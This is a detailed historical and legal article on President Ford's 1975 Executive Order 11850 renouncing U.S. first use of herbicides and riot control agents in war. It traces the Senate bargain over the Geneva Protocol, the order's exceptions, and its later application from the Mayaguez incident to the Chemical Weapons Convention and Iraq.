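# Executive Order 11850: Ford's 1975 renunciation of first use of herbicides and riot control agents in war

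## Why did the United States renounce first use of herbicides and tear gas in 1975?

In *Executive Order 11850* (1975), President Gerald Ford renounced U.S. first use of herbicides and riot control agents in war. He allowed a few exceptions and required the President's advance approval for any use in war.

Herbicides, of which Agent Orange is the best known in war, kill plants. Armies have sprayed them to strip away an enemy's cover or destroy its crops. Riot control agents, such as the tear gas CS, irritate the eyes and airways, but their effects wear off soon after exposure ends. A state that renounces first use of a weapon promises not to use it before its enemy does, but keeps the right to retaliate.

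Ford renounced most wartime uses of herbicides and tear gas to settle a dispute with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee over the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using poisonous gases and bacteriological methods in war. A President may ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the senators present vote to consent, and a treaty normally reaches the Senate floor only if the committee sends it there. From 1970 to 1974 the committee held up the Protocol because the administration insisted that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides. Ford kept that legal position but gave up most such uses as a matter of policy. The senators accepted this, and the United States joined a treaty it had proposed almost fifty years earlier. Ford issued the renunciation as an executive order, which is a written presidential directive. It binds the executive branch, including the armed forces, but a later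 President can change or revoke it.

### Herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam

American forces sprayed roughly 20 million gallons of herbicide over South Vietnam between the early 1960s and 1971. They sprayed mostly forest, to expose trails, base camps and ambush sites, but also some crops. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, believed that defoliation made ambushes smaller and rarer, and that crop destruction forced enemy troops to grow food instead of fighting. Their views appear in the U.S. State Department's *Report on the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, which an interagency group finished in August 1971. But a number of American civilian officials working on pacification, the campaign to win over the rural population, reported that crop destruction had hurt the campaign on balance, and the embassy in Saigon cabled that no one had clearly established the military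 value of spraying large areas.

Secretary of State Dean Rusk said in March 1965 that troops would use tear gas only for riot control or similar situations. Units soon went well beyond that, putting CS tear gas into bunkers, caves and tunnels, dropping it around downed pilots, and firing it at suspected mortar positions. In late 1971, Ronald Spiers sent the White House a set of field reports in a *Memorandum From the Chairman of the National Security Council Interdepartmental Political-Military Group*. According to one, a North Vietnamese regiment held out for two days against artillery and B-52 strikes until two helicopter loads of CS grenades dislodged it, and the attackers took the position in two hours with two casualties. According to another, a platoon threw ten grenades into a cave and 44 fighters came out without firing a shot.

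The services had picked these anecdotes themselves, and there was little other evidence. They had not recorded tear gas use separately, so the interagency group could not say how often each kind of use had occurred. The White House's Office of Science and Technology objected that without such figures nobody could judge what the gas had contributed. Later testimony cast doubt on the claim that the gas spared civilians. At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, published as *Chemical Weapons Ban Negotiation Issues* (1992), the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson quoted a declassified 1973 report on CS in Vietnam. The report concluded that the much-advertised use of the gas where civilians were mixed in with the enemy had not prevented civilian casualties as hoped.

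Meselson helped organise a 1967 petition in which some 5,000 scientists asked President Lyndon Johnson to stop using chemical weapons against people and crops in Vietnam. In 1992 he was still arguing against tear gas, on grounds that did not depend on its being especially cruel. Soldiers who carry lethal weapons, he said, will use gas to make those weapons more effective, not to replace them. He also argued that permitting any use of gas in war weakens the general abhorrence of poison, which he thought was the strongest barrier against worse kinds of gas warfare.

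The United States stopped spraying herbicides before the legal dispute over them ended. With the Senate in mind, the White House announced a phase-out of herbicide operations on 26 December 1970, while a temporary ban on Agent Orange was still in force. The *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Program* (1971) records that by early 1971 a committee of under secretaries had agreed to stop destroying crops and was considering whether to announce the decision before the Senate hearings on the Geneva Protocol. On 11 February, Secretary of State William Rogers sent President Richard Nixon a memorandum, *The Geneva Protocol* (U.S. State Department, 1971), urging an immediate end to all herbicide use in Vietnam. He thought the Senate would probably consent to the treaty if the administration could settle that one point.

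That month the American command in Vietnam stopped crop spraying and defoliation from fixed-wing aircraft. American herbicide operations ended on 1 May, although Washington later permitted some clearing around bases until December. Rogers was too hopeful, because the administration still claimed the right to resume spraying, and the senators objected to that claim.

### The dispute over the Geneva Protocol

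The Protocol bans states from fighting with "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", with any similar liquid, material or device, or with bacteriological methods. Meselson explained in a paper on the treaty's history that the Protocol still allows states to develop and produce such weapons, and to use them in reprisal. Many governments joined on the condition that the ban would lapse if an enemy broke it. In effect, the treaty prohibits only first use.

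American diplomats had started the negotiations that led to the Geneva Protocol. A Senate committee reported the treaty favourably in 1926, but the Army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry lobbied hard against it, according to NTI's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, and the full Senate never voted. President Harry Truman withdrew it from the Senate after the Second World War along with other dormant treaties, and it remained withdrawn until the Vietnam War. In 1966 Hungary charged at the United Nations that American use of tear gas and herbicides violated the Protocol, and the United States answered that the treaty did not cover non-toxic gases or herbicides.

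Few governments agreed with the United States. On 16 December 1969, the UN General Assembly declared, by 80 votes to 3 with 36 abstentions, that international law forbade the use of all chemical and biological agents in international armed conflict. Only Australia and Portugal voted with the United States. Alva Myrdal, the Swedish disarmament ambassador, had argued that tolerating the milder agents risked escalation to the deadly ones, and that a government could let its police use tear gas and its farmers use weedkiller while forbidding both in war. The American delegate replied that the Assembly should not interpret treaties by resolution.

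The American view that the 1925 Geneva Protocol did not cover herbicides had some basis. NTI points out that herbicides were unknown in 1925, so the drafters cannot have had them in mind, though it considers the merits of the whole debate unclear. The American case was weaker for tear gas, because the phrase "other gases" is broad and Britain had said as early as 1930 that it included tear gas. In 1970 the British government kept that view but exempted CS, arguing that CS, unlike the older gases, did not harm people. The exemption helped the United States but offered little support in principle for its reading of the Protocol.

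Nixon, meanwhile, was trying to take the lead on these weapons. On 25 November 1969 he unilaterally renounced biological warfare. He also reaffirmed that the United States would not be the first to use lethal chemical weapons, extended that pledge to incapacitating ones, and promised to resubmit the Protocol to the Senate. The pledge did not cover tear gas or herbicides. When the Protocol went back to the Senate on 19 August 1970, Rogers's covering report stated the understanding that it did not cover them either. A U.S. State Department paper on the submission shows that the administration did not plan to write this understanding into the Senate's resolution or formally notify the other parties. The administration wanted the senators only to know of the understanding and acquiesce.

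The committee declined. After hearings that closed in March 1971, its chairman, J. William Fulbright, wrote to Nixon that many members would rather wait than ratify with a restrictive understanding attached. The interagency group then forecast that the Protocol would fall short of two thirds with the administration's reading attached, and probably also with the opposite reading if the administration opposed it. It would almost certainly pass only if the President himself changed position. This forecast explains why nothing moved for three years, since the committee could block the treaty but could not get it through alone.

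The dispute over the Protocol soon delayed a second treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons, and its negotiators left the ban on using them to the Protocol. Nixon sent the convention to the Senate on 10 August 1972, but the committee held it until the dispute was settled. This gave Fulbright a good deal of leverage, because the convention could not enter into force anywhere until the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all ratified it.

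### The choice in 1974

Henry Kissinger put the decision to Ford in a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* in the autumn of 1974, a few months after Nixon's resignation. Ford had to weigh the military benefits of keeping the option to use herbicides and tear gas first against the political damage of staying out of the Geneva Protocol.

On the military side, he accepted that tear gas had saved American and allied lives in Vietnam and that herbicides had been useful in selected instances. But both had worked partly because of the enemy the Americans faced there. Good masks remove most of the effect of tear gas, and an enemy such as the Soviet Union could retaliate in kind. Herbicides take from hours to months to work, and the aircraft spraying them must be able to fly low and slow without much risk. In 1971 the Office of Science and Technology had also warned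 that, because the Warsaw Pact countries classed tear gas and herbicides as chemical warfare, using either against them might provoke retaliation with lethal gas, which their troops were better equipped to survive. The Defense Department answered that a government would treat the use of lethal gas as a fundamental political decision and would not base it on American use of tear gas. Vietnam gave this view some support, since no such escalation had happened there, but the North Vietnamese had little with which to retaliate.

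The political damage was easier to measure. Kissinger told Ford that of the 98 parties to the Protocol, 4 had sided with the United States and 52 had expressly disagreed. These figures seem to rest on the 1969 vote. In the interagency group's breakdown, 51 parties voted against the American position, and France abstained but made clear that it also disagreed. On that reading, the four supporters were Australia, Portugal, Japan and Britain, though Britain agreed only about CS. Kissinger also reminded Ford that the United States was the only militarily important country outside the Protocol, that the stalemate was using up the goodwill from Nixon's 1969 announcement, and that the Soviet Union and Britain were waiting on the United States to bring the biological convention into force.

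The Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of first use. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) were willing to give it up except for riot control and clearing vegetation around bases. They differed on the legal form. The table compares the routes from the 1971 report with those Kissinger described three years later.

| Route | Backing in 1974 | Attraction | Drawback |
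|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a ban toward each state that confirms the same duty | State Department | No one-sided legal obligation | Different duties toward different countries |
| Treat the Protocol as covering both agents | ACDA's first choice | Surest route to Senate consent | Looks like an admission that Vietnam practice was unlawful |
| Negotiate an annex or a separate treaty | Defense, as a fallback | The same binding limits for every party | Long delay and another Senate vote |
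| Ask the International Court of Justice | None | Legal cover until the court answers | Probable defeat in court, little help in the Senate |
| Renounce first use as national policy | Defense, as a fallback; acceptable to ACDA | No reinterpretation, no new procedure | Easier to reverse than a legal duty |

A state that renounces something as national policy promises to forgo it without accepting that international law requires it to. This appealed to the administration after Vietnam mainly because it would not have to concede that the spraying had been illegal. Britain and Japan, which had taken a risk by supporting the American interpretation of the treaty, would also not be left alone in defending it. Kissinger acknowledged that critics might say a later government could reverse a policy more easily than a formal treaty obligation.

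He recommended it anyway, in a form that kept more uses than State or ACDA thought necessary. He proposed that Ford give up herbicides except around bases, and give up tear gas as an offensive weapon but keep it for defensive situations in which it could save lives. *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* reported that same year that Fred Iklé, ACDA's director, had earlier asked for permission to sound out Congress on a similar plan to give up only the offensive uses.

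### The bargain with the Senate

Ford approved, but he would make the concession only if he got something in return. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 279* (1974), dated 2 November, set out what he was prepared to renounce and instructed Iklé to first sound out key senators, in confidence, on both treaties.

On 6 December, Iklé reported back to Ford in his *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that many committee members, including Hubert Humphrey, were well disposed to a compromise. Fulbright had shown some sympathy but refused to commit himself. The terms had changed slightly since November. The wording in Ford's decision could have been read as keeping some unspecified offensive uses of tear gas, so Iklé and the agencies rewrote it to limit the exceptions to defensive uses. They also added an exception for protecting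 convoys behind the lines.

Fulbright's staff wanted to know what the Pentagon was giving up. On 9 December Dick Moose (1974) passed on a paper from the executive branch listing the uses that the new policy would prohibit, including attacks on enemies in bunkers, caves and tunnels, and suppressing fire around helicopter landing zones. This was a real concession, because these were among the uses that the Defense Department had praised most warmly three years before.

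Elliot Richardson (1974), Nixon's former Secretary of Defense and Attorney General, wanted the treaty but disliked the deal. He wrote to Fulbright on 5 December that the administration had found "the worst of both worlds". The few uses it meant to keep were closer to police work and rescue than to warfare, he argued, and the Protocol would not forbid them even on the broad reading. The United States could therefore accept that reading and lose almost nothing. By holding to the narrow reading, it left other countries legally free to use the weapons it was giving up. This is a strong objection, and the administration had no very good legal answer to it. It refused because changing its reading would have seemed an admission about Vietnam, and because the Defense Department would tolerate a policy but not a new reading of the treaty.

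Iklé presented the terms to the committee on 10 December. In his *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, he said that the President would conform American policy to them "assuming the Senate consents". He spent much of his time on the biological convention. Some 36 countries had ratified it, more than enough for it to enter into force once the three depositary governments did so too. The United States had already destroyed its own biological stockpile, so by not ratifying, it was only denying itself other countries' legal commitment to do the same.

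The committee then asked, as Kissinger had foreseen, what legal impediment would stop a later President from widening the permitted uses. The U.S. State Department's *Geneva Protocol*, an official history of the treaty, records Iklé's reply that there would be "no formal legal impediment". But he said the policy would be "inextricably linked" with the Senate's consent, and he thought a President was extremely unlikely to change it without going back to the Senate because the political repercussions would be so grave. The senators had wanted a legal promise but knowingly accepted a political one, and they put it on record by stating in the committee's report that they attached particular importance to this reply.

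The committee then approved both treaties unanimously on 12 December, and the Senate consented to the Protocol on 16 December by 90 votes to none, with 10 members not voting. *United States* (1975) reprints the tally from the Congressional Record.

Ford signed the instruments of ratification for both treaties on 22 January 1975. At the ceremony he said that the executive order on herbicides and tear gas was "being issued today", and the White House's *Statement by the President* (1975) said the same. But he did not sign the order until 8 April. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the ceremony gives both dates but does not explain the eleven weeks between them.

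The treaty dates suggest one reason Ford did not sign the order until April 1975. A President's signature on an instrument of ratification does not bind the country. Under the Geneva Protocol, the obligation begins when the government deposits the instrument with France. Ford had said in January that he would delay the deposit for the biological weapons convention until Britain and the Soviet Union were ready. That deposit took place on 26 March, and the convention entered into force the same day. Ford signed the order on 8 April, and the United States deposited its ratification of the Protocol on 10 April, the day the Federal Register published the order. Officials seem to have held the order until the Protocol was about to take effect for the United States. Redrafting may also have caused some of the delay, since the April text mentions the rescue of escaping prisoners and the December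 text does not. Both explanations are inferences from the dates and the wording, and the first seems more likely.

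## What does the order forbid, and what does it allow?

The order is less than a page long. In the opening paragraph, Ford renounced first use of herbicides in war as a matter of policy, except on and immediately around U.S. bases. He also renounced first use of riot control agents in war, except "in defensive military modes to ..." and the order gives four examples of such uses. Section 1 requires the Secretary of Defense to ensure that the armed forces use neither kind of chemical in war without the President's advance approval. Section 2 directs him to issue whatever rules he thinks necessary to make the forces observe the policy.

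Section 1 requires the President's approval for any use of herbicides or riot control agents in war, although the policy covers only first use and has exceptions. A commander therefore needs approval to use tear gas for one of the four listed purposes or in response to an enemy's use of it.

### The President's approval

Ford meant Section 1's requirement of advance presidential approval to cover even the uses he had excepted, though this might not be clear from the order alone. In his *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Iklé told Ford that troops would need that approval under every exception. The Army took the same view in its 2003 field manual. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Army Manual Describes Doctrine on Riot Control Agents*, the manual let only the President authorise riot control agents in war, even for defence, though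 the Secretary of Defense could authorise them to protect or recover nuclear weapons.

The approval rule was older than the order. When Nixon left tear gas and herbicides out of his 1969 pledge, the National Security Council's National Security Decision Memorandum (NSDM) 35 provided for a separate directive on authorising them. That directive was NSDM 78, which the Nixon Library dates to 11 August 1970, eight days before the Geneva Protocol went back to the Senate. Ford kept its requirements in force when he made his decision in November 1974. His order moved the rule from an internal memorandum into a published document, where a change would be easier to notice, but added no new check.

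The military had already complained that requiring advance approval can cause delay. In *Memorandum JCSM–487–73*, Moorer (1973), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted broader authority to use tear gas when evacuating civilians or guarding nuclear weapons. He argued that gas helps only if troops can use it quickly, and that waiting for permission could cancel the benefit. He also thought it impractical to write a contingency plan for every likely situation so that authority could be delegated beforehand. Ford's order requires approval "in advance", but nothing in Section 1 requires a fresh approval for each incident, so a President could presumably approve a type of use for a whole operation before it began.

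The order does not stop a President from approving a use outside the exceptions. Section 1 sets no test for approval and does not mention the four listed uses. A President who approved a gas attack on enemy bunkers would contradict the policy in the opening paragraph, but the Secretary of Defense, who must uphold that policy, works for the President. Officials had told the Senate committee, in the questions and answers that Moose passed on, that any unlisted use would have to be "closely analogous" to the listed ones, but Ford did not put that phrase into the order.

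### How the exceptions changed

The table compares Ford's decision of November 1974, the terms Iklé gave the Senate committee in December, and the order of April 1975.

| Subject | November 1974 | December 1974 | April 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule for tear gas | No first use as an offensive weapon to increase casualties | No first use except to save lives in a defensive way | As in December |
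| Riots | Any riot, including one by prisoners of war | Only in areas under direct and distinct U.S. military control | As in December |
| Civilians | Wherever gas can reduce civilian casualties | Only where civilians also mask or screen an attack | As in December |
| Rescue | Any rescue mission | Remotely isolated people, such as downed aircrews and passengers | Downed aircrews, passengers and escaping prisoners, in remotely isolated areas |
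| Convoys | Not listed | Rear areas outside the combat zone | Rear areas outside the zone of immediate combat |
| Herbicides | U.S. bases and their immediate perimeters | As in November | As in November |

The change to the general rule mattered most. The National Security Council's looser November wording listed "defensive military modes to save lives" as one item among four, and troops could arguably still have dropped CS on an empty trail to keep the enemy off it. Iklé turned that item into the heading that governs the whole list, so the December terms prohibited every first use unless it was defensive and saved lives. Kissinger recorded Ford's approval of the new terms in *National Security Decision Memorandum 281*.

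The April changes were smaller, and they narrowed the exceptions in some ways and widened them in others. In December, Iklé's *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* had given downed aircrews only as an example of isolated people whom troops might rescue. The order's rescue exception covers only aircrews, passengers and escaping prisoners, so it adds escaping prisoners but no longer includes a ground patrol cut off by the enemy. For convoys, the order replaced "combat zone", which can mean a whole theatre of war, with "zone of immediate combat", which is probably smaller. If so, the new wording lets troops protect convoys with gas somewhat closer to the fighting. The drafters may only have been tidying the wording.

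### "Such as" and "defensive"

The order introduces its four tear gas uses with the words "such as", so the list is not complete. Arms Control Law's *‘Tear-gas’: authorised at home, banned in war?* (2020) stresses this point, and Congress and the Pentagon later relied on it. An unlisted use must still be defensive and save lives. The requirement to save lives excludes little by itself, since the Defense Department had argued in 1971 that CS saved lives in almost every use in Vietnam, including attacks on fortified positions. The limit therefore depends mostly on the word "defensive", which Ford did not define.

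Iklé came close to defining it at the December hearing, where he read out ten uses the policy would prohibit. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reprinted them in its 1992 hearing record. Besides attacks on bunkers and fire around landing zones, they included supporting an assault on a built-up area, suppressing anti-aircraft fire, capturing prisoners for intelligence, and denying the enemy a trail, an ambush site or a food store. But Iklé called these uses illustrative too, and some common uses of tear gas appear on neither list.

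The Defense Department study that Spiers sent to the White House in 1971 mentions several combat uses of riot control agents: breaking contact with an enemy, countering an ambush or a sniper, firing back at mortars, and pulling out a patrol or its wounded. A platoon that throws CS grenades to escape an ambush is defending itself and may well save lives. This is close enough to a rescue that a President could probably approve it within the policy. Firing CS at a mortar crew is more doubtful because, although it protects the people being shelled, it is also an attack on an enemy position.

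Meselson told the senators in 1992 that the situations on Ford's list had seldom arisen even in Vietnam, where commanders could use CS as they thought best. The services' records are too poor to check his claim, but if he was right, Ford gave up most of what American troops had done with CS.

### Six cases

Ford gave up **defoliating supply routes**. The herbicide exception has no "such as" and no clause about saving lives, so a commander could not justify defoliation by showing that bare roadsides prevent ambushes. The 1971 Defense Department study identified twelve purposes that herbicides had served in Vietnam. Only two clearly fall under the exception: clearing fields of fire around installations and controlling vegetation in depots.

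The policy allows troops to clear vegetation with herbicides only at American bases, only in the immediate defensive perimeter, and only under the regulations that govern herbicides at home. The interagency report that the U.S. State Department published had assumed in 1971 that the Protocol would not prohibit clearing vegetation inside bases, even without the exception. The perimeter was the more valuable part of the exception because attackers use undergrowth there to approach unseen. Read literally, Section 1 requires the President's approval even for this clearing if the base is in a war.

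Iklé's list prohibits **gassing a bunker to drive fighters into fire**. Officials also assured the committee that they did not contemplate using gas with lethal fire to make the fire deadlier. Iklé ruled out gas against enemies in caves and made no exception for troops who meant to capture them. His prohibition therefore covers attacks like the one in Vietnam that brought 44 fighters out of a cave without a shot, which a defender of the practice could cite.

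**Quelling a prisoner-of-war riot** is the easiest of the tear gas exceptions to justify. Meselson, who opposed gas in war, doubted that the Protocol's ban on "use in war" applied to a riot on territory clearly under the control of the government using the gas. The order requires American control to be "direct and distinct", which seems to exclude a camp run by an ally. If the riot happens during a war, Section 1 again requires the President's approval. Because a riot needs a quick response, the exception is of little practical use unless the President has approved such uses beforehand.

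**Rescuing a downed pilot.** The policy allows tear gas if the pilot is in a remotely isolated area. If the pilot lands in a town, a commander would have to argue that the words "such as" allow uses beyond those listed. The policy is also hard to apply when forces use gas alongside bombs and guns. In one of the Vietnam field reports, airmen dropped CS cluster munitions "combined with other ordnance" to get a pilot out of very hostile country. The gas plainly helped the rescue, but it may also have made the other weapons more effective, and the officials' assurance to the committee does not distinguish between these effects.

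Troops may use gas if the enemy is using civilians to mask or screen an attack and the gas can reduce civilian casualties. It is not enough that civilians live nearby. In another Vietnam report, a unit under heavy fire from a village put 80 mortar rounds of CS into it in two and a half minutes, then swept it without casualties. Ford's November wording would have allowed this use of gas, but the final wording probably does not, because the report does not describe the villagers as a screen and the sweep resembles an assault on a built-up area. Even so, Michael Krepon, president of the Stimson Center, an arms control research group, told the Senate committee in 1992 that the exception was too broad.

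The Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons and forbids riot control agents as a method of warfare, has since called some of these exceptions into question. Clinton (1994), in *Message to the Senate on the Impact of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, accepted that the prevailing international reading ruled out using the agents in rescues, or against attackers screened by civilians, where fighters and civilians mix. He held that they could still be used to control riots and to protect rear-area convoys.

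### What the order leaves alone

Ford did not define "war". He can hardly have meant only declared wars, since Congress had never declared one in Vietnam, but it is less clear where war begins. Moorer had pointed out that NSDM 78 did not cover peacetime use outside American bases or "situations short of war", such as recovering Americans kidnapped by a mob. Ford kept the words "in war", so his order neither prohibits nor authorises tear gas in such operations.

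Ford did not define riot control agents either. Officials had told the committee that the term meant only agents "accepted and used domestically" for riot control and law enforcement. Under that definition, the category could grow whenever American police adopted a new agent. Meselson raised a similar worry in 1992 about an American proposal for the chemical weapons treaty. He argued that police practice differs between countries and that chemists keep producing agents with new effects.

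The United States may still retaliate with herbicides or riot control agents if the President approves. It may also research, manufacture and stockpile both, train troops to use them, and supply them to allies, so the armed forces could resume the old practices fairly quickly if a President allowed it. The order does not cover domestic police.

The order apparently does not restrict civilians working in a war zone. Ford renounced first use on behalf of "the United States", but Sections 1 and 2 cover only the armed forces. In 2005 employees of Blackwater, a private security company, released a canister of CS over a checkpoint in Baghdad. The Federation of American Scientists called this anomalous, because soldiers would have needed the President's permission. The release is hard to reconcile with the policy, but the contractors do not appear to have broken any instruction in the order.

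### Legal force

Ford issued the order under his general powers as President and Commander-in-Chief and cited no specific statute. The U.S. Code, the collection of federal laws, includes the order's text, but that does not make it a statute. The order binds the armed forces through the chain of command, and a soldier who disobeys the Secretary of Defense's rules can face military discipline. A later President can amend or revoke it with another order.

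When the U.S. Senate (1997) consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention, it attached a condition that the President take no measure to "alter or eliminate" Executive Order 11850. Arms Control Law concludes that the condition rules out any change. The day after the Senate consented, Clinton (1997) promised in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* to implement its conditions, but without prejudice to his constitutional powers, which he said no such condition could alter. It is unclear who would prevail in a dispute over the condition, or who could bring one before a court.

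The Senate's condition protects the order's exceptions as much as its ban. In 1994 Clinton had planned to replace Ford's order with a new one fitted to the treaty, and the Senate's wording was an obstacle to that plan. The condition does less to stop a President who wants to use riot control agents more widely, because he could approve a new use under Section 1 without changing the order.

Nobody outside the government verifies compliance. The order does not require the President to tell Congress about an approval or the armed services to record what they use, and it gives other countries no right to inspect. Krepon, who wanted to keep some of the exceptions, acknowledged in 1992 that serious abuses were possible. He thought supporters like him had a special duty to watch for abuses and speak out.

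## Has the order restrained American forces since 1975?

American forces are known to have used tear gas in war only rarely since Ford signed the order, and there is no known case of them spraying herbicides as a weapon. The order is only part of the reason. Large-scale spraying had ended four years before it was signed, and since 1997 the Chemical Weapons Convention has also restricted tear gas. The order's clearest effect has been on procedure. Officials who wanted to use tear gas in a war have had to ask the President and explain how the use fit Ford's exceptions.

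### Vietnam and the *Mayaguez*

Ford first applied the approval rule nine days after signing the order. On 4 April 1975, as South Vietnam collapsed, the Secretary of Defense had asked for authority to disperse crowds with tear gas during an emergency evacuation. Ford approved the request on 17 April. His memorandum, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Cambodia* (1975), covers two tear gases, CS and the older CN, for the whole evacuation. Ford evidently thought he could approve a type of use for an operation without ruling on each incident.

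The *Mayaguez* incident was a harder case. On 12 May 1975, Cambodian forces seized the American container ship and its crew of about 40. American aircraft then tried to stop boats from taking the crew to the mainland. On the evening of 13 May, Washington time, a pilot saw people who looked like Westerners on the bow of one boat. Aircraft dropped riot control agents and fired across its bow, but the boat reached port, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SS Mayaguez/Kaoh Tang Island Operation*, a military narrative of the rescue.

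The Joint Chiefs believed Ford had authorised the gas orally at a National Security Council meeting. David Elliott of the Council's staff advised Kissinger to get the approval in writing, because Congress had recently raised concerns about tear gas in Vietnam. In a note of 13 May, in the same Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library file, a secretary warned that forces had already used the agents and that the written approval would need "appropriate dating" once Ford signed it. This looks like a plan to backdate the approval. The file copy is unsigned. If the Joint Chiefs were right about the meeting, the use still complied with the order, which requires advance approval but not written approval.

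Kissinger's draft also had to explain why the use fitted the policy, since Ford's list of people whom troops may rescue with gas does not include captured seamen. He argued that recovering them was "analogous" to the listed rescues. Officials had promised the Senate that unlisted uses would be "closely analogous", but his draft omitted "closely". Rescuing a captured crew is a modest extension of rescuing downed airmen, but the extension came only five weeks after Ford signed the order.

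The military's 14 May order for the main assault again authorised riot control agents. The next morning, local time, Air Force jets dropped tear gas on the *Mayaguez* before marines boarded it, according to the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department). The marines found nobody aboard. The Cambodians had already moved the crew elsewhere, and released them the same day. The gas contributed nothing to their recovery, though the commanders could not have known that the ship was empty.

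### The Chemical Weapons Convention

For two decades after Ford signed it, the order was the main American rule on using tear gas and herbicides in war. The Department of Defense's *Directive S-3145.2* (1987), which governed planning for lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons, left both out because the order already covered them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in April 1997, ended that kind of planning. Its members promise never to use chemical weapons, even in retaliation. The convention's ban on riot control agents "as a method of warfare" has no exception for retaliation either, whereas Ford had given up only first use.

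The convention does not define "method of warfare". According to Kastan's *The Chemical Weapons Convention and Riot Control Agents* (2012), the negotiators deliberately left the phrase vague to win wider acceptance, particularly from the United States. He notes that treaties on the conduct of war usually restrict "methods or means", where means are the weapons and methods are the ways forces use them. By restricting only methods, the drafters may have left room for some uses of tear gas in a war zone. The convention also permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including domestic riot control, but does not specify whether soldiers abroad can count as enforcing the law.

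The preamble to the Chemical Weapons Convention recognises that existing agreements and principles of international law prohibit herbicides as a method of warfare, but the convention's articles do not ban them. The articles define toxic chemicals as those that harm humans or animals, which excludes chemicals that harm only plants. Ford's order therefore remains the more specific limit on American use of herbicides.

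The convention seemed to require a narrower policy on tear gas than Ford's. In his 1994 message, Clinton accepted that it prohibited using the gas solely against combatants and that it also ruled out two of Ford's listed uses in situations where fighters and civilians mixed. He told the Pentagon to speed up work on non-chemical alternatives for those mixed situations, but added that the United States would not consider itself bound by the restriction in them if the international understanding changed.

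The Senate stopped him from replacing Ford's order as he had planned. Tear gas was one of the disputes that held up ratification in 1997. Ford himself joined the public appeal for the convention, and a day later Clinton (1997) announced that negotiators had reached an agreement on riot control agents. The Senate wrote the result into condition 26 of its resolution of 24 April, which Arms Control Law reprints. The President had to certify that the convention did not restrict American use of riot control agents, even against combatants, in three kinds of operation:

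- peacetime operations in the area of a conflict to which the United States is not a party
- peacekeeping with the consent of the host state
- peacekeeping in which the UN Security Council has authorised force

The same condition froze Ford's order. According to the Congressional Record, the Senate made its conditions "binding upon the President".

Clinton (1997) gave the certification the next day, describing these operations as ones in which American force stays below the level that triggers the laws of war. That description makes the certification consistent with a treaty that restricts only methods of warfare. The bar on changing Ford's order is harder to reconcile with the treaty, because the order still lists the two uses that Clinton had thought the treaty ruled out.

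American troops soon used tear gas as peacekeepers. On 28 August 1997, their helicopters dropped it on a crowd in the Bosnian town of Brcko while NATO-led forces were evacuating more than 40 international police officers. Four days later, another American unit used it after about 250 people attacked with sticks and stones. Arms Control Law reports that these incidents made other members of the convention uneasy. The incidents fell outside Ford's order if peacekeeping does not count as war, and they were much closer to policing than to combat.

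### Iraq and Afghanistan

President George W. Bush authorised riot control agents for the Iraq war in 2003. A Pentagon spokesman confirmed on 23 April that troops could use them in specific circumstances, such as controlling rioting civilians, according to the Arms Control Association's *Military Authorized to Use Riot Control Agents in Iraq*. W. Hays Parks, an Army legal adviser, had explained that the President could delegate his authority to the combatant commander, the senior officer responsible for the region. Delegation makes the rule easier to apply in fast-moving combat, but the President may then know little about any particular use.

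Britain, the main American ally in the invasion, refused to do the same. Its defence secretary, Geoffrey Hoon, said that British troops would not use such chemicals in any military operation or on any battlefield. Critics told the Arms Control Association that American use would look hypocritical in a war that Washington had justified largely by Iraq's chemical weapons. Some added that the gas would mainly hurt civilians, because Iraqi soldiers had masks.

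It is unclear whether American troops used tear gas for the battlefield purposes Bush had authorised. At a September 2006 hearing, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *U.S. Policy and Practice with Respect to the Use of Riot Control* (2008), Senator John Ensign, a Nevada Republican, spoke of an "apparent lack of use" in Iraq and Afghanistan. He complained that policy banned tear gas for any purpose on the battlefield, which overstated the written rules. But Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had also complained about the restrictions in February 2003, calling them a "straightjacket". He said troops could shoot people in situations where they could not use tear gas on them.

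The Pentagon's witnesses told the committee that combatant commanders had all the authority they had requested, consistent with the convention and the order. This could mean that commanders saw little use for tear gas, or that they did not request authority they expected Washington to refuse. The committee also asked whether commanders thought gas would be very useful in ways that policy did not allow, but the published record omits the answer.

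Blackwater contractors released CS over a Baghdad checkpoint in 2005, but the incident is weak evidence of whether soldiers obeyed Ford's order. When The New York Times reported the release in January 2008, a military spokesman would not describe the rules then in force for riot control agents, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

### The 2006 statute

Ensign thought the State Department was reading the policy too strictly, and in July 2005 he proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill. His first draft would have allowed riot control agents "in combat and in other situations for defensive purposes to save lives". Critics feared this would make combat a new category of permitted use. To win support, he removed "in combat and", restored the President's role in approving any use, and changed the heading from a "Statement of Policy" to a "Restatement of Policy", according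 to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Struggles With Riot Control Agent Policy*. The Senate then adopted the amendment 98 to 1. Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, supported it on the understanding that it "creates no new law, and changes no U.S. policy".

The statute, which became law on 6 January 2006, declares that riot control agents are not chemical weapons and that the armed forces may use them in war "in defensive military modes to save lives". These uses include the purposes listed in Ford's order, which the statute calls "illustrative", so Ford's list is not complete. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* records that Congress also ordered a report on how often, and in what circumstances, the forces had used the agents since January 1992. That report was almost three months overdue by the September hearing.

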